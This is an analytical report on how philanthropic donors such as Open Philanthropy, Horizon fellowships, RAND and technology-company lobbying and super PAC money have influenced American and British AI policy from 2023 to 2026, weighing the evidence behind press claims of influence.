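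Bordelon also reported that some placements had less to do with AI bills than the list of offices suggests. Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had limited involvement in AI policy. A Senate Commerce Committee aide said the committee's fellow, whom it had since hired, had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, which supports semiconductor manufacturing and research.

The grants are nearly as well documented. Bordelon reported nearly $3 million for the first class, and Open Philanthropy's record gives $2,869,940. Good Ventures' *Open Philanthropy Technology Policy Fellowship (2022)* dates the award to January 2022. The money paid for the fellows, training, and support to some host organisations. Much larger sums went to think tanks. By Bordelon's account, the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that advises the government, received $15.5 million in April and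 May 2023. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) received $97 million in two grants, one before its launch in 2019 and one in 2021.

Only $5.5 million of RAND's money was for AI research, and the other $10 million was for biosecurity. Jason Matheny, RAND's chief executive and the founding director of CSET, could spend both grants as he saw fit. He was already arguing for work on existential risks in 2006, so these grants look more like support for someone who agreed with the donor than an attempt to change his mind.

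RAND's spokesman, Jeffrey Hiday, told Bordelon that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis. A CSET spokeswoman said the centre has complete discretion over its research and recommendations. Grant totals can't show whether these assurances are true. Bordelon wrote that CSET got almost all its funding from Open Philanthropy, which would give its staff a reason to keep the donor happy even if nobody at Open Philanthropy ever asked for anything.

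On 19 April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a scientist at RAND, emailed a detailed proposal for licensing AI to several people at the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder established. Alstott wrote that he had shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. Hiday confirmed the email's contents and said Alstott wanted the proposal kept private because it was unfinished.

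Alstott, who worked at a donor-funded organisation, was taking a specific policy to people who help write laws. Bordelon didn't report what any of the 40 recipients did with it. He noted that RAND's AI grant came in the same month, but the timing makes it less likely that the grant produced the proposal, because by 19 April Alstott already had a detailed draft and had shown it to dozens of people.

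Spokespeople for Horizon and Open Philanthropy said that neither group screened fellowship applicants for their beliefs about long-term AI risks. Bordelon found a Google document, last updated by Open Philanthropy in August 2022, that invited candidates who shared its interests in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts". It also welcomed ideological diversity and did not require any particular worldview. Open Philanthropy's original call for applicants, which had a September 2021 deadline, was aimed at people who were interested in the long-term effects of AI and biotechnology or had relevant experience or expertise.

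None of this amounts to a test of belief, but a class could still lean towards the donor's views because people who already worry about a subject are more likely to apply for a fellowship on it. Where Horizon advertises also affects who applies. *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, a listing on an effective altruism website, categorises the programme under global catastrophic risks. Horizon also recruits through a Rutgers University jobs site, which presumably reaches many people with no connection to effective altruism.

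Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said that it played no active role in screening, training or placing fellows, even before Horizon became independent. But the 2021 call for applications went out in Open Philanthropy's name, said that outside advisers would "help us review and evaluate applications", and gave Open Philanthropy a say in whether to renew a fellowship. The "us" may have meant Horizon's founders, who Levine said had started the programme as consultants to Open Philanthropy.

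The photographs are the weakest evidence. They come from a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 and show at least two Horizon fellows, who worked for Rounds and Heinrich. Senators often bring staff to meetings, and a picture can't show whether a fellow influenced the discussion. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley and one of the main critics of Open Philanthropy in the article, also attended.

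### From a grant to a bill

Bordelon wrote that Horizon fellows on Capitol Hill "appear to be taking direct roles in writing AI bills". He pointed out that Open Philanthropy had listed "drafting legislation" among their duties. But that phrase comes from the 2021 call, which described the job before any fellow had started it.

The possible link between Open Philanthropy and Blumenthal's licensing plan runs through Horizon, which Open Philanthropy had funded. Levine would not say how much Open Philanthropy had spent on fellows since the first $3 million, and Horizon's executive director, Remco Zwetsloot, did not answer when Bordelon asked what share of its current funding came from Open Philanthropy. Horizon's website listed a fellow in Blumenthal's office whose previous employer was OpenAI. Blumenthal and Hawley then published a framework that included licensing. The documents do not show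 whether the fellow worked on it. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether the fellow was helping with the plan, and insisted that the senator makes his own decisions. The conclusion that the money led to the plan therefore relies on the fellow's presence in the office.

Blumenthal could easily have got the idea elsewhere. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommended licensing in testimony to a subcommittee that Blumenthal chaired. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress wants to regulate AI. Big Tech is eager to help* (2023) described OpenAI's suggestion as a possible "government-run licensing or registration system". Hawley supported the plan, although Bordelon doesn't list him among the senators with a Horizon fellow. Alstott's proposal may also have reached Blumenthal's staff, in which case donor-funded work could have influenced the plan without the fellow's involvement.

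The connection to donor funding is better documented for Heinrich's office. The 2022 grant record lists Max Katz, an astrophysicist who had worked for the chipmaker Nvidia, as Heinrich's fellow. Katz's biography says he would support the office's work on technology and energy, as well as the Senate AI Caucus. But Bordelon doesn't connect any Horizon fellow in that office with a particular bill, and a spokesperson said that Heinrich's AI fellow always worked under senior aides.

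Some reporting does link a sponsor and its fellow to specific legislation. In 2016, POGO's *The Insidious (and Totally Legal?) Way That Industry Has Infiltrated Congress* described Robert Bartolo, a fellow in Senator Bob Casey's office sponsored by IEEE-USA, an organisation for engineers. Bartolo wrote in a report to IEEE-USA that he had worked with a Senate committee to put parts of Casey's clean-vehicle bill into a highway bill. IEEE-USA had recommended a network of charging stations much like the one in Casey's bill. But this doesn't show that the sponsor changed anything. Bartolo had applied for the fellowship because he wanted to work on climate change, and the highway bill did not leave committee while he was in Congress.

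Most of the effects described in Bordelon's article are critics' predictions. Raji expected licensing to entrench a few companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, worried that Congress would deal with AI only once and would focus on speculative dangers when it did. Levine answered that rules for the most advanced models would burden the richest companies and spare smaller ones. Bordelon wrote that many experts dispute this, but he also reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had opposed licensing that June because it "looks like picking winners", even though it might have favored his company.

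The closest thing to an observed effect is a remark by Senator Mitt Romney. After a hearing in September, he said testimony from Alstott and others "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". The word "underscored" suggests he was already frightened.

### From the headline to the retellings

The headline's "took over" goes well beyond the text. In the article, fellows are "involved in negotiations", and the network is "pushing" policymakers and "potentially" crowding out other worries. Horizon was also a small programme. According to *Want to work on US emerging tech policy?*, a post for prospective applicants, its first two classes had 15 and 20 fellows, many of them outside Congress. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) placed more than 270 scientists and engineers in Congress and federal agencies in 2023 alone. Still, a few people in the right offices, such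 as those of Schumer's three partners, can matter more than hundreds elsewhere. But any control the network had over Washington was short-lived. The following year, *In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* described how a campaign led by IBM and Meta had caused important lawmakers to tone down their warnings.

Other outlets made even stronger claims. In *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter published on 17 October, Lazzaro (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly" wielding influence. "Covertly" is a fair description of Alstott's email but a less fair one of the fellowships, because Horizon named its fellows and their host offices on its website. Lazzaro also described the fellows as "directly influencing AI policy" and left out the replies from Horizon, Open Philanthropy and the Senate offices.

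The Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news service, called Open Philanthropy "left-wing." It based the label on Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's political donations, which had gone overwhelmingly to Democrats, and on their foundations' grants. The label may fit the donors, but it is misleading about the fellowship, because two of Schumer's three partners were Republicans who also had fellows. Unlike Lazzaro, the news service included Levine's statement that Horizon was separate from Open Philanthropy.

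The New American's *Big Money AI Tech Network Has Tentacles Throughout Washington* went further and accused "deep-pocketed companies" of stoking fears about AI to get policies that would increase their profits. Bordelon's critics had suspected that AI companies would benefit from the network, but the money he traced came from a philanthropic funder. Showing that companies paid for the campaign would require evidence of company money, which he did not report in October.

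Effective altruists who discussed the article online mostly complained that Bordelon had held critics to a lower standard than defenders. For example, he quoted Venkatasubramanian asking what claims of catastrophe were based on, without mentioning how much people in the movement had written in answer. But some thought it reasonable to ask about Open Philanthropy's ties to AI companies. In another discussion, one person argued that donors worried about extinction should ask how often general expertise in technology policy leads to the outcomes they want. The link could be weak or even negative, since a well-informed adviser might conclude that the danger is exaggerated.

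Zwetsloot gave Horizon's fullest public reply on 30 November, in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said he had run the fellowship independently from the beginning and that fellows and their hosts choose what to work on. Some had studied how to audit AI tools for equity, and one had helped run a government programme that provided free Covid tests and masks. These examples counter the idea that all the fellows work on extinction risk, but they don't help answer the question about Blumenthal's plan.

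Zwetsloot also said that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to use the fellowship to influence specific policy outcomes. This rules out a donor who wants a particular bill passed, but it would do little to restrict one who works through field-building.

### The argument for disclosure

David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, thought Open Philanthropy's use of Horizon suggested an attempt to hide where the fellows came from. He compared it to the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC using a supposedly independent foundation to place foreign policy experts in congressional offices. Tim Stretton, who directs POGO's work on Congress, told Bordelon that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have specific policy interests. He described Horizon's programme as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress".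 Levine said it was misguided to think that Open Philanthropy, its funders or its grantees were motivated by money. He and Zwetsloot noted that other groups also fund fellows.

Congress's existing rules are easier to apply to fellows funded by companies than to those funded by philanthropies. POGO quotes the Senate's ethics manual, under which a fellow may not work on issues related to the interest of the "company or industry providing such funding". This plainly covers an oil company's fellow who works on drilling. Open Philanthropy is not a company, and if it wants strict AI laws because it fears a catastrophe, that may not be an "interest" in the manual's sense. A broad reading would also restrict fellows from charities and campaign groups. POGO itself has had two fellows on House committees, and it makes its fellows agree not to work on issues that would benefit it.

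Disclosure is easier to defend because the public can learn who pays a fellow before anyone decides whether the payment is improper. But disclosure in the Senate has worked badly. POGO compared a directory of AAAS fellows with the Senate's files and found 230 placements between 2008 and 2018. Only 42 per cent of the fellows had submitted at least one of the two required ethics forms, and 30 per cent had submitted both.

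Even a complete form may reveal little, because the organization sponsoring a fellow does not have to name its own donors. POGO describes an institute whose fellows correctly listed it as their source of income. Their forms did not show that its sponsors included Coca-Cola and the American Petroleum Institute. A Horizon fellow could likewise name Horizon without mentioning Open Philanthropy, which is close to Skaggs's concern.

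Horizon's more recent funding is even harder to trace. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a page compiled from tax filings, shows $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable in 2024. Both manage charitable accounts for donors whose names need not be made public, so a senator who wanted to know who was ultimately paying for a fellow would have to ask Horizon.

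### Fellows paid by technology companies

Seven weeks after his first article, Bordelon (2023) reported in *Key Congress Staffers in AI Debate Are Funded by Tech Giants* on a fellowship linked much more directly to the AI industry. AAAS had placed six AI fellows in the Senate that October. About 35 per cent of their funding came from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia, and the rest from foundations, nonprofits and individuals. Horizon gave $150,000, which Zwetsloot called "leftover general funds".

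The idea came from Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft executive who still advised Microsoft's chief executive and also advised OpenAI. Over dinner in July, he told the head of AAAS that its next regular class of fellows would arrive too late to help Congress with AI. He then wrote to friends who ran technology companies and asked for money. Mundie said he had acted on his own initiative, and argued that good policy requires talking to the people who build the technology. AAAS said the companies had no influence over who became a fellow or where they worked.

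This report has better evidence than the October article about how a programme began, because the person who started it described it on the record, but its evidence about what the fellows did is no better. The companies had a much more obvious interest in the result than Open Philanthropy did, since the laws under discussion would apply to their own products. Stretton objected to both programmes on the same grounds, and compared the new one to big banks funding staff on the Banking Committee.

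Heinrich and Rounds each had one fellow from each of the two programmes. If a bill from either office had suited Open Philanthropy, a reporter would have had to find out which fellow worked on it and what the permanent staff contributed. The same would have been true of a bill that suited OpenAI, because OpenAI directly helped to fund one fellow in each office and the other fellow's sponsor had received money from one of OpenAI's early donors.

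An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Bordelon that congressional offices were "woefully underfunded and understaffed" and that fellowships were an essential way to recruit experts. Travis Moore had run into the same lack of expertise as legislative director for Congressman Henry Waxman. When he had to work out a position on a cybersecurity bill, nobody in Congress could answer his questions, so he asked a big technology company and felt deeply uncomfortable doing so. He later founded TechCongress, which has placed technology fellows on Capitol Hill since 2016. It had stopped taking corporate money by the time of Bordelon's report.

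Judging from Moore's story, without Horizon some offices might have had no technical adviser, and others might have relied more on companies. Companies still offer other kinds of help. Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* that a technology industry nonprofit flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia and other companies, which were lobbying Congress to override state AI rules.

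Kevin Kosar, who studies Congress at the American Enterprise Institute, raised a different objection to fellowships, that fellows usually leave within a year or two, so Congress never builds up its own expertise. Moore told Bordelon that two-thirds of TechCongress fellows wanted to stay but just under a third could. TechCongress' *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025) reports that 35 of its 130 fellows had become congressional staffers by the end of 2025. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a recommendation to donors, claims that every Horizon fellow who had completed the programme stayed in policy or public service. That is a looser standard, because a job at a think tank would count. Still, fellows' work over the following decade may matter more to a donor who wants lasting influence than anything they draft in their first year.

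The AAAS programme also outlasted the excitement of 2023. Wood (2025) reported that it chose six AI fellows from more than 230 candidates to work in Congress for the year starting in September 2025.

### Horizon and the export controls

In 2025 the conservative Washington Examiner returned to Horizon over a different policy. Its article *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* was about export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Many effective altruists support these controls, as do national security hawks with no interest in effective altruism. By then Horizon had placed fellows in nine Republican congressional offices and six Democratic ones, which makes the Daily Caller News Foundation's description of the programme as "left-wing" seem even less accurate.

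The Examiner had evidence, which Bordelon lacked, of what some fellows worked on and not just which offices they worked in. In Horizon's own profiles of its fellows, it found two whose work had involved export controls. One had supported them at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had researched them at the Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers them. Both received offers to continue working in government. The profiles don't show whether the committee or the agency would have acted differently without them.

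The article's main example is the GAIN AI Act, which Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced in August. It would have given American customers priority over foreign ones in buying the most advanced chips, and senators added it to their version of the annual defence bill. Banks had hosted a Horizon fellow, and during that time his office worked with Senator Elizabeth Warren's on letters that raised concerns about Nvidia's relationship with China. The article does not make clear whether the fellow was still in the office when Banks's staff drafted the bill. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape it.

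Horizon answered that it takes no policy positions and that the host organisation alone decides a fellow's work. A source close to Horizon told the Examiner that fellows held a wide range of views on export controls and effective altruism, and that some had published essays against heavy regulation of AI. The Examiner also repeated Stretton's 2023 remark about the AI industry putting its staff into Congress. The remark fits this case poorly because giving priority to American buyers might well have pleased American AI companies, but it threatened the foreign sales of Nvidia, the industry's most important chip supplier.

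## Reporting on whether the networks changed policy

The reports on fellowships showed that donors paid people who worked close to policy decisions, but not what those people changed. In mid-December 2023, another of Bordelon's Politico investigations came much closer to showing an effect on policy. *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role in Biden's AI order* connected RAND, which had received large grants from Open Philanthropy, with the text of the order.

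### RAND and the executive order

President Joe Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. Its fourth section required companies to tell the government how they trained and protected their most powerful models and how those models performed in safety tests. Bordelon traced much of this section to RAND.

The Senate Commerce Committee (2024) later published a letter from Ted Cruz, then its senior Republican, to RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny. Cruz set out Bordelon's findings and added his own accusations. He wrote that Matheny had acknowledged RAND's help with the order days before Biden signed it. Politico reported that Jeff Alstott and other RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, particularly for Section 4, but a RAND spokesperson described the work as initial recommendations for some provisions. Liberty Nation, a conservative commentary site, quoted an unnamed AI researcher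 from Bordelon's reporting as saying that RAND had gone beyond a "technical assistance operation" and become an "influence operation".

RAND and its critics therefore agree that it helped, but they disagree about whether the White House already knew what it wanted, and an anonymous opinion can't settle that.

Cruz made a claim that is easier to check when he wrote that the order "captures all six" of a RAND official's recommendations. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, had presented the recommendations to a Senate subcommittee on 19 September, six weeks before Biden signed the order. The table compares them with the order and combines the two proposals on gene synthesis.

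| What Alstott proposed | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Owners of very large computing clusters report them, secure them and check who is using them | Owners report them; the Commerce Department drafts rules on identifying foreign customers of cloud companies |
| Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations must protect them from theft | Developers above the same threshold report what protection they use |
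| Independent assessors review these models, and unsafe ones can be held back | Developers report the results of safety tests; nobody gains the power to hold a model back |
| A safe harbour lets companies share safety problems | No general equivalent |
| Gene synthesis companies check their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences | The White House draws up a screening framework, which binds buyers who use federal research money |

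Cruz correctly identified the subjects but misjudged the substance. The order omitted the safe harbour and mostly replaced duties to act with duties to report. Most importantly, it left out the power to stop a release, which would have made the system a form of licensing. Only RAND's private drafts could show whether the White House rejected RAND's stronger ideas or the drafts were milder than RAND's public testimony.

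The best sign of a direct link is that the number 10^26 appears in both documents. But Alstott chose it because it was several times more computing than any AI system had used. Anyone who wanted rules to cover future models but not existing ones might have picked the same round number.

Another possible source is the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies earlier in 2023. Sella Nevo, who directs a research centre at RAND, told VentureBeat that these already covered the protection of model weights, the files that contain a trained model. He said that his centre had not been directly involved in the order and that its work had not affected the security rules, though it might have influenced other parts indirectly. Nevo had an interest in defending his employer, but the dates support him about the weights. His colleagues could still have contributed earlier,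 because Alstott had been circulating a licensing proposal since the spring.

The grants do not explain much about the timing either. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* lists $10.5 million given to RAND in October, the month of the order, in addition to the grants from that spring. That money can hardly have paid for drafts that RAND had already written. The earlier AI grant is more relevant. Open Philanthropy said it was for training people in technology policy and producing information that policymakers needed. Luke Muehlhauser, who had written Open Philanthropy's study of how fields grow, recommended the grant. So the donor was paying for the ability to advise governments, as RAND has done for decades.

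Matheny and Alstott had both worked at the White House before they joined RAND, and officials might well have asked for their help whoever funded their work. The grants may have given them more staff and time to respond. To show that the grants did more than that, a reporter would need RAND's dated drafts and the administration's own outline of the order from before RAND was involved. Cruz sensibly asked RAND to explain its part in detail and to identify everyone who had worked on the order. In the same letter, he wrongly called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of AI companies.

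Others simplified Bordelon's finding as they repeated it. The Daily Beast wrote that RAND had "heavily shaped" the whole order, but the reporting on RAND mainly concerned Section 4, and other sections deal with workers, civil rights and privacy.

### Britain's summit on AI safety

British journalists and campaigners made a similar argument about Rishi Sunak. As prime minister in 2023, he set up a Frontier AI Taskforce and invited governments to an AI safety summit at Bletchley Park that November. Laurie Clarke's Politico article, *How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans* (2023), linked his concern about extinction to people from the effective altruism movement.

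Before the summit, the campaign group The Citizens (2023) examined the people around the taskforce and reported conflicts of interest involving technology companies, as well as "several adherents" of effective altruism. It objected to the government's focus on "a far-off apocalypse" at the expense of present harms. Byline Times (2023) asked what was motivating the British strategy and whether public money was benefiting private interests. These are reasonable questions to ask of a public body, but answering them requires more evidence than a list of affiliations.

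The decision to hold a summit had several other possible causes. Sunak announced it in June 2023, when, according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), policymakers were close to panic. Hundreds of scientists and technology executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had just signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. The New Statesman (2026) reported that Demis Hassabis, a leading British scientist and DeepMind's chief executive, also briefed Sunak that year on whether AI threatened human existence. Sunak could therefore have become concerned about the risk without hearing about it from effective altruists.

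These causes were still partly connected to the donors, because the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement, had received money from Open Philanthropy. Philanthropy may have helped gather the signatures, though it did not create the reputations that made politicians notice them.

The investor Matt Clifford had more direct responsibility than most of the people on the campaigners' lists. By his own account, he led the design of the taskforce and then the preparations and negotiations for the summit. In 2024 a new Labour government asked him for a plan to take advantage of AI's opportunities, and he served as the prime minister's adviser until summer 2025. His career suggests ministers can use the same adviser for quite different purposes. The taskforce survived the change of government and is now the AI Security Institute.

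The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, cites Clarke's article to support the broader claim that existential risk has often drawn public and policy attention away from the harms of corporate control. The British case can show that the risk of extinction received a great deal of attention in 2023. A researcher who wanted to show that this attention displaced something else would have to find work on present harms that officials dropped or postponed to make room for the summit.

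### Newcomers and specialists

At the end of December 2023, Bordelon's *When Silicon Valley's AI warriors came to Washington* described a culture clash between advisers linked to effective altruism and the specialists already working on technology and security in Washington. The article does not trace a particular law or regulation to the newcomers.

Established specialists' resentment of newcomers is some evidence that the newcomers matter, since specialists would have less reason to complain about people everyone ignored. But the resentment may also come from competition for jobs and grants. Nevo told VentureBeat that effective altruists had until recently been one of the main groups working on AI safety and security, so anyone with long experience in the field had probably met them. If he is right, an official looking for an expert on these risks in 2023 had few choices outside the network.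 Donors would then have influenced policy mostly by making some experts available earlier than others, much as the funders of bioethics did.

China policy is a good test of how much influence such access brings. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accused think tanks linked to effective altruism of using their access to the Biden White House to promote an AI arms race. But security hawks wanted much the same policy, and Jacobin is a socialist magazine that opposed it. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* later reported that the Trump administration had approved sales of sophisticated AI chips to China. The think tanks still existed, but they couldn't prevent the decision. Whatever influence they had under Biden seems to have depended on officials who already wanted to hear from them.

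### How much companies spend on lobbying

Any account of donors' influence also has to allow for the companies that wanted something else. In *Who is spending the most lobbying on AI policy?*, an analysis for TIME, Henshall (2024) found that 451 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before. Amazon, Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft each spent more than $10 million on lobbying of all kinds. Many companies publicly said they would cooperate with regulation, but in private meetings they tended to ask for permissive or voluntary rules.

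In *Generative Influence*, a report for the consumer group Public Citizen, Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted 3,570 people who lobbied on AI at least once in 2025, about a quarter of all federal lobbyists. They also counted lobbyist-client pairings, because one lobbyist may work for several clients. Corporations and their trade groups accounted for 82 per cent of the 6,110 pairings. The rest belonged to a mix of unions, universities and advocacy groups, and AI safety organisations can have made up only part of that mix.

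Bloomberg Government reported that lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI work in 2025. The largest companies have kept increasing their own lobbying spending. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter of 2026, more than one for every two members of Congress. Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic spent $1.97 million and OpenAI $1.2 million in the second quarter, both records. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter, the most of any big technology company.

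The lobbying totals are hard to compare with the grants. They can include spending unrelated to AI, because companies don't have to say how much of a payment relates to AI, and Bloomberg Government's search terms included "big data" and "robotics". Bloomberg's total also left out lobbying by companies' own staff. cainhillier found in *Feeling the Elephant* that nearly all the earlier filings that seemed to concern the federal override of state AI laws were really about banks and other financial institutions. Many of the corporate lobbyists also weren't opposed to AI safety. The Recording Industry Association of America, for example, paid more than $1 million to protect copyright.

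Grants are just as hard to compare. Coefficient Giving's $205 million for work on advanced AI since January 2024 looks large beside a year of lobbying fees, but much of it paid for research that senators are unlikely to read. Research grants can still affect legislation by determining who has the expertise to draft it, whereas a lobbyist can ask for a change to a specific clause the week before a vote.

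In 2024, ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* reported that lawmakers and lobbyists considered the industry's campaign successful, citing the lack of movement on AI bills. Lobbyists have a reason to take credit, and most bills in Congress fail anyway. Still, blocking legislation is much easier than writing it, so companies could have had more effect on the outcome even if the donors' network had more effect on the early drafts.

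### Campaign money is separate from grants

American charities may not support or oppose candidates, while super PACs are political committees that exist to do so and can raise and spend unlimited sums. A report that adds a foundation's research grants to a super PAC's advertising spending therefore combines money that has different legal purposes and often comes from different donors.

In *AI safety money floods into political races*, Curi (2026) reported for Axios in October that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races in the 2026 election cycle. She did not count grants from Coefficient Giving, which she described as a philanthropy that had funded AI safety groups for years. The political donors included researchers at OpenAI and the nonprofit Redwood Research. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and is active in New York's effective altruist community,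 told her that he gave because he feared industry money would frighten candidates into silence.

After the election, Gage (2026) reported in *The AI factions* that AI-focused super PACs alone had spent $72.3 million. Groups that favoured regulation spent $44.4 million of this, and groups on the industry's side spent $27.9 million. Her figures come from official filings compiled by Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds.

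Philanthropists were not the only source of the larger sum. Anthropic gave $40 million to the nonprofit behind Public First, a network of groups that backs candidates in both parties who favour AI rules. Guardrails Alliance, another group on this side, drew on teachers' unions and workers in the AI industry. Pho and Waldron (2026), in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss' politics for Anthropic's*, found that the biggest donors among OpenAI's employees gave hundreds of thousands of dollars to Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York, and to groups supporting him. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was funding the other side. By 2026, the divide was no longer simply between donors who wanted regulation and companies that resisted it.

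The results are weak evidence of what the money bought. Leading the Future, the industry network funded by Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, lost all three of its competitive races in the general election, but Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that day. The effect of that wave is easy to see among the Public First candidates whom Gage lists, since all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost, even though they shared a backer.

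Winning an election may not produce the policy a donor wants. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores, who lost the Democratic primary in June to Micah Lasher. Hashim and Irwin (2026) noted in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that Lasher then endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Public opinion was also changing donors' behavior. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, described AI super PACs changing tactics in response to a backlash from both parties.

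### What happened to the predictions of 2023

The critics Bordelon quoted in 2023 worried about licensing and about a Congress preoccupied with speculative dangers, but those fears were never properly tested. Congress did not enact Blumenthal and Hawley's licensing plan, and Biden's order did not include one. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. In their early 2026 report, Tanglis and O'Grady judged that Congress had still not meaningfully regulated AI.

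In 2025 Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. Critics had expected Congress to neglect present harms like this one. Attention to extinction may still have done damage, since Congress might otherwise have passed several such laws instead of one narrow one.

The failures also don't show that the network had no influence. An adviser can persuade senators that a danger deserves hearings, or supply the option they end up debating, and still lose the vote because companies or party leaders oppose it. Definitions can also stay in use after the policy they were written for is revoked. California's law on frontier AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than "10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The wording matches Biden's order,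 which Trump had revoked eight months earlier. Someone who judged RAND's influence only by whether the order survived would miss this reuse, although it is uncertain whether the number came from RAND.

In June 2026 Trump issued an order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. An analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), described the result as licensing in practice.

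If a Democratic administration had done this in 2024, many reporters would have looked for a Horizon fellow's involvement. Instead, it happened under a president whose allies, according to Curi, were attacking Anthropic and safety advocates linked to effective altruism. People from the network may have helped, but the framework's origins are hard to trace because, as The Information reported in November, the administration was refusing to release information about it.

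The White House kept its voluntary approach through the autumn. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, reported that Trump had created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, who promised to assess AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. At its first meeting, according to Hashim and Irwin, the group commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of AI models, and asked for a way to report incidents. Alstott had raised much the same subjects in 2023. By October 2026, however, AI systems had been involved in a series of security incidents, so officials did not need a think tank to know that such incidents could happen.

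Congress may also act soon. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals on frontier AI as they stood on 4 December 2026, when none was law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would come closest to the licensing proposed in 2023, because companies would need approval before releasing an advanced model.

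If Schiff's bill passes, donors who have supported this kind of rule for years may claim credit, and their critics will readily agree that they were responsible. But the same donors were active in 2024, when similar ideas made no progress. Since then, voters have become more hostile to the industry, Anthropic has funded candidates who want regulation, and Democrats have won control of Congress from January. A reporter could start with the bill's approval clause and ask Schiff's staff who wrote the first version, what they had been reading, and which parts they changed after companies and safety groups saw it.

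## Maps of money and affiliations

Bordelon usually started with particular offices and documents and looked for the money behind them. Other investigators start by listing the grants of a few donors, then map how the recipients are connected through shared staff, board seats and past jobs. Their findings have been used in a political fight. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that the Trump administration had attacked effective altruism for promoting AI "doom", and that critics saw the attacks as a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

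### How investigators build a map

An investigator mapping this funding first has to decide what to include. Macroscopic Ventures, a nonprofit that gave about $30 million in 2025, is a hard case. According to the EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures*, it works on conflict, catastrophic misuse of AI, and AI welfare (the wellbeing that AI systems might have). Counting all $30 million as funding to reduce extinction risk would include money for philosophers who study whether machines have minds, but leaving the group out would miss its grants on misuse. It also invested in Anthropic's first two large funding rounds, so it could appear on the map as a donor or as part of the industry.

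The investigator next collects the grants, but public records are incomplete. Transformer reported that Coefficient Giving had put more than $205 million into work on advanced AI since January 2024. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists commitments of $168 million for 2024 and $351 million for 2025, or $519 million in all. The two figures may cover different kinds of work, and a donor can commit money long before the grant appears in a database.

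Maps based only on grants leave many organisations unconnected, so investigators add links through people, such as a director who used to work for a grantee or an adviser who sits on two boards. These links are usually accurate, but they are easy to find, because a person with five past employers, each with five donors, can be linked to a donor in 25 ways. In a small field with one dominant donor, almost anyone will have a link to that donor. Such links are informative only if people outside the supposed network have fewer of them, so someone has to check those people too.

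Adding up grants can also count the same money twice. If a donor gives $10 million to a fund and the fund passes $6 million to a laboratory, an investigator who adds both grants gets $16 million, although only $10 million entered the field. Multi-year grants can distort annual totals as well. Coefficient Giving's recent $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, covers three years, so a 2026 total that includes the whole grant contains money that Epoch will spend in 2028 or later.

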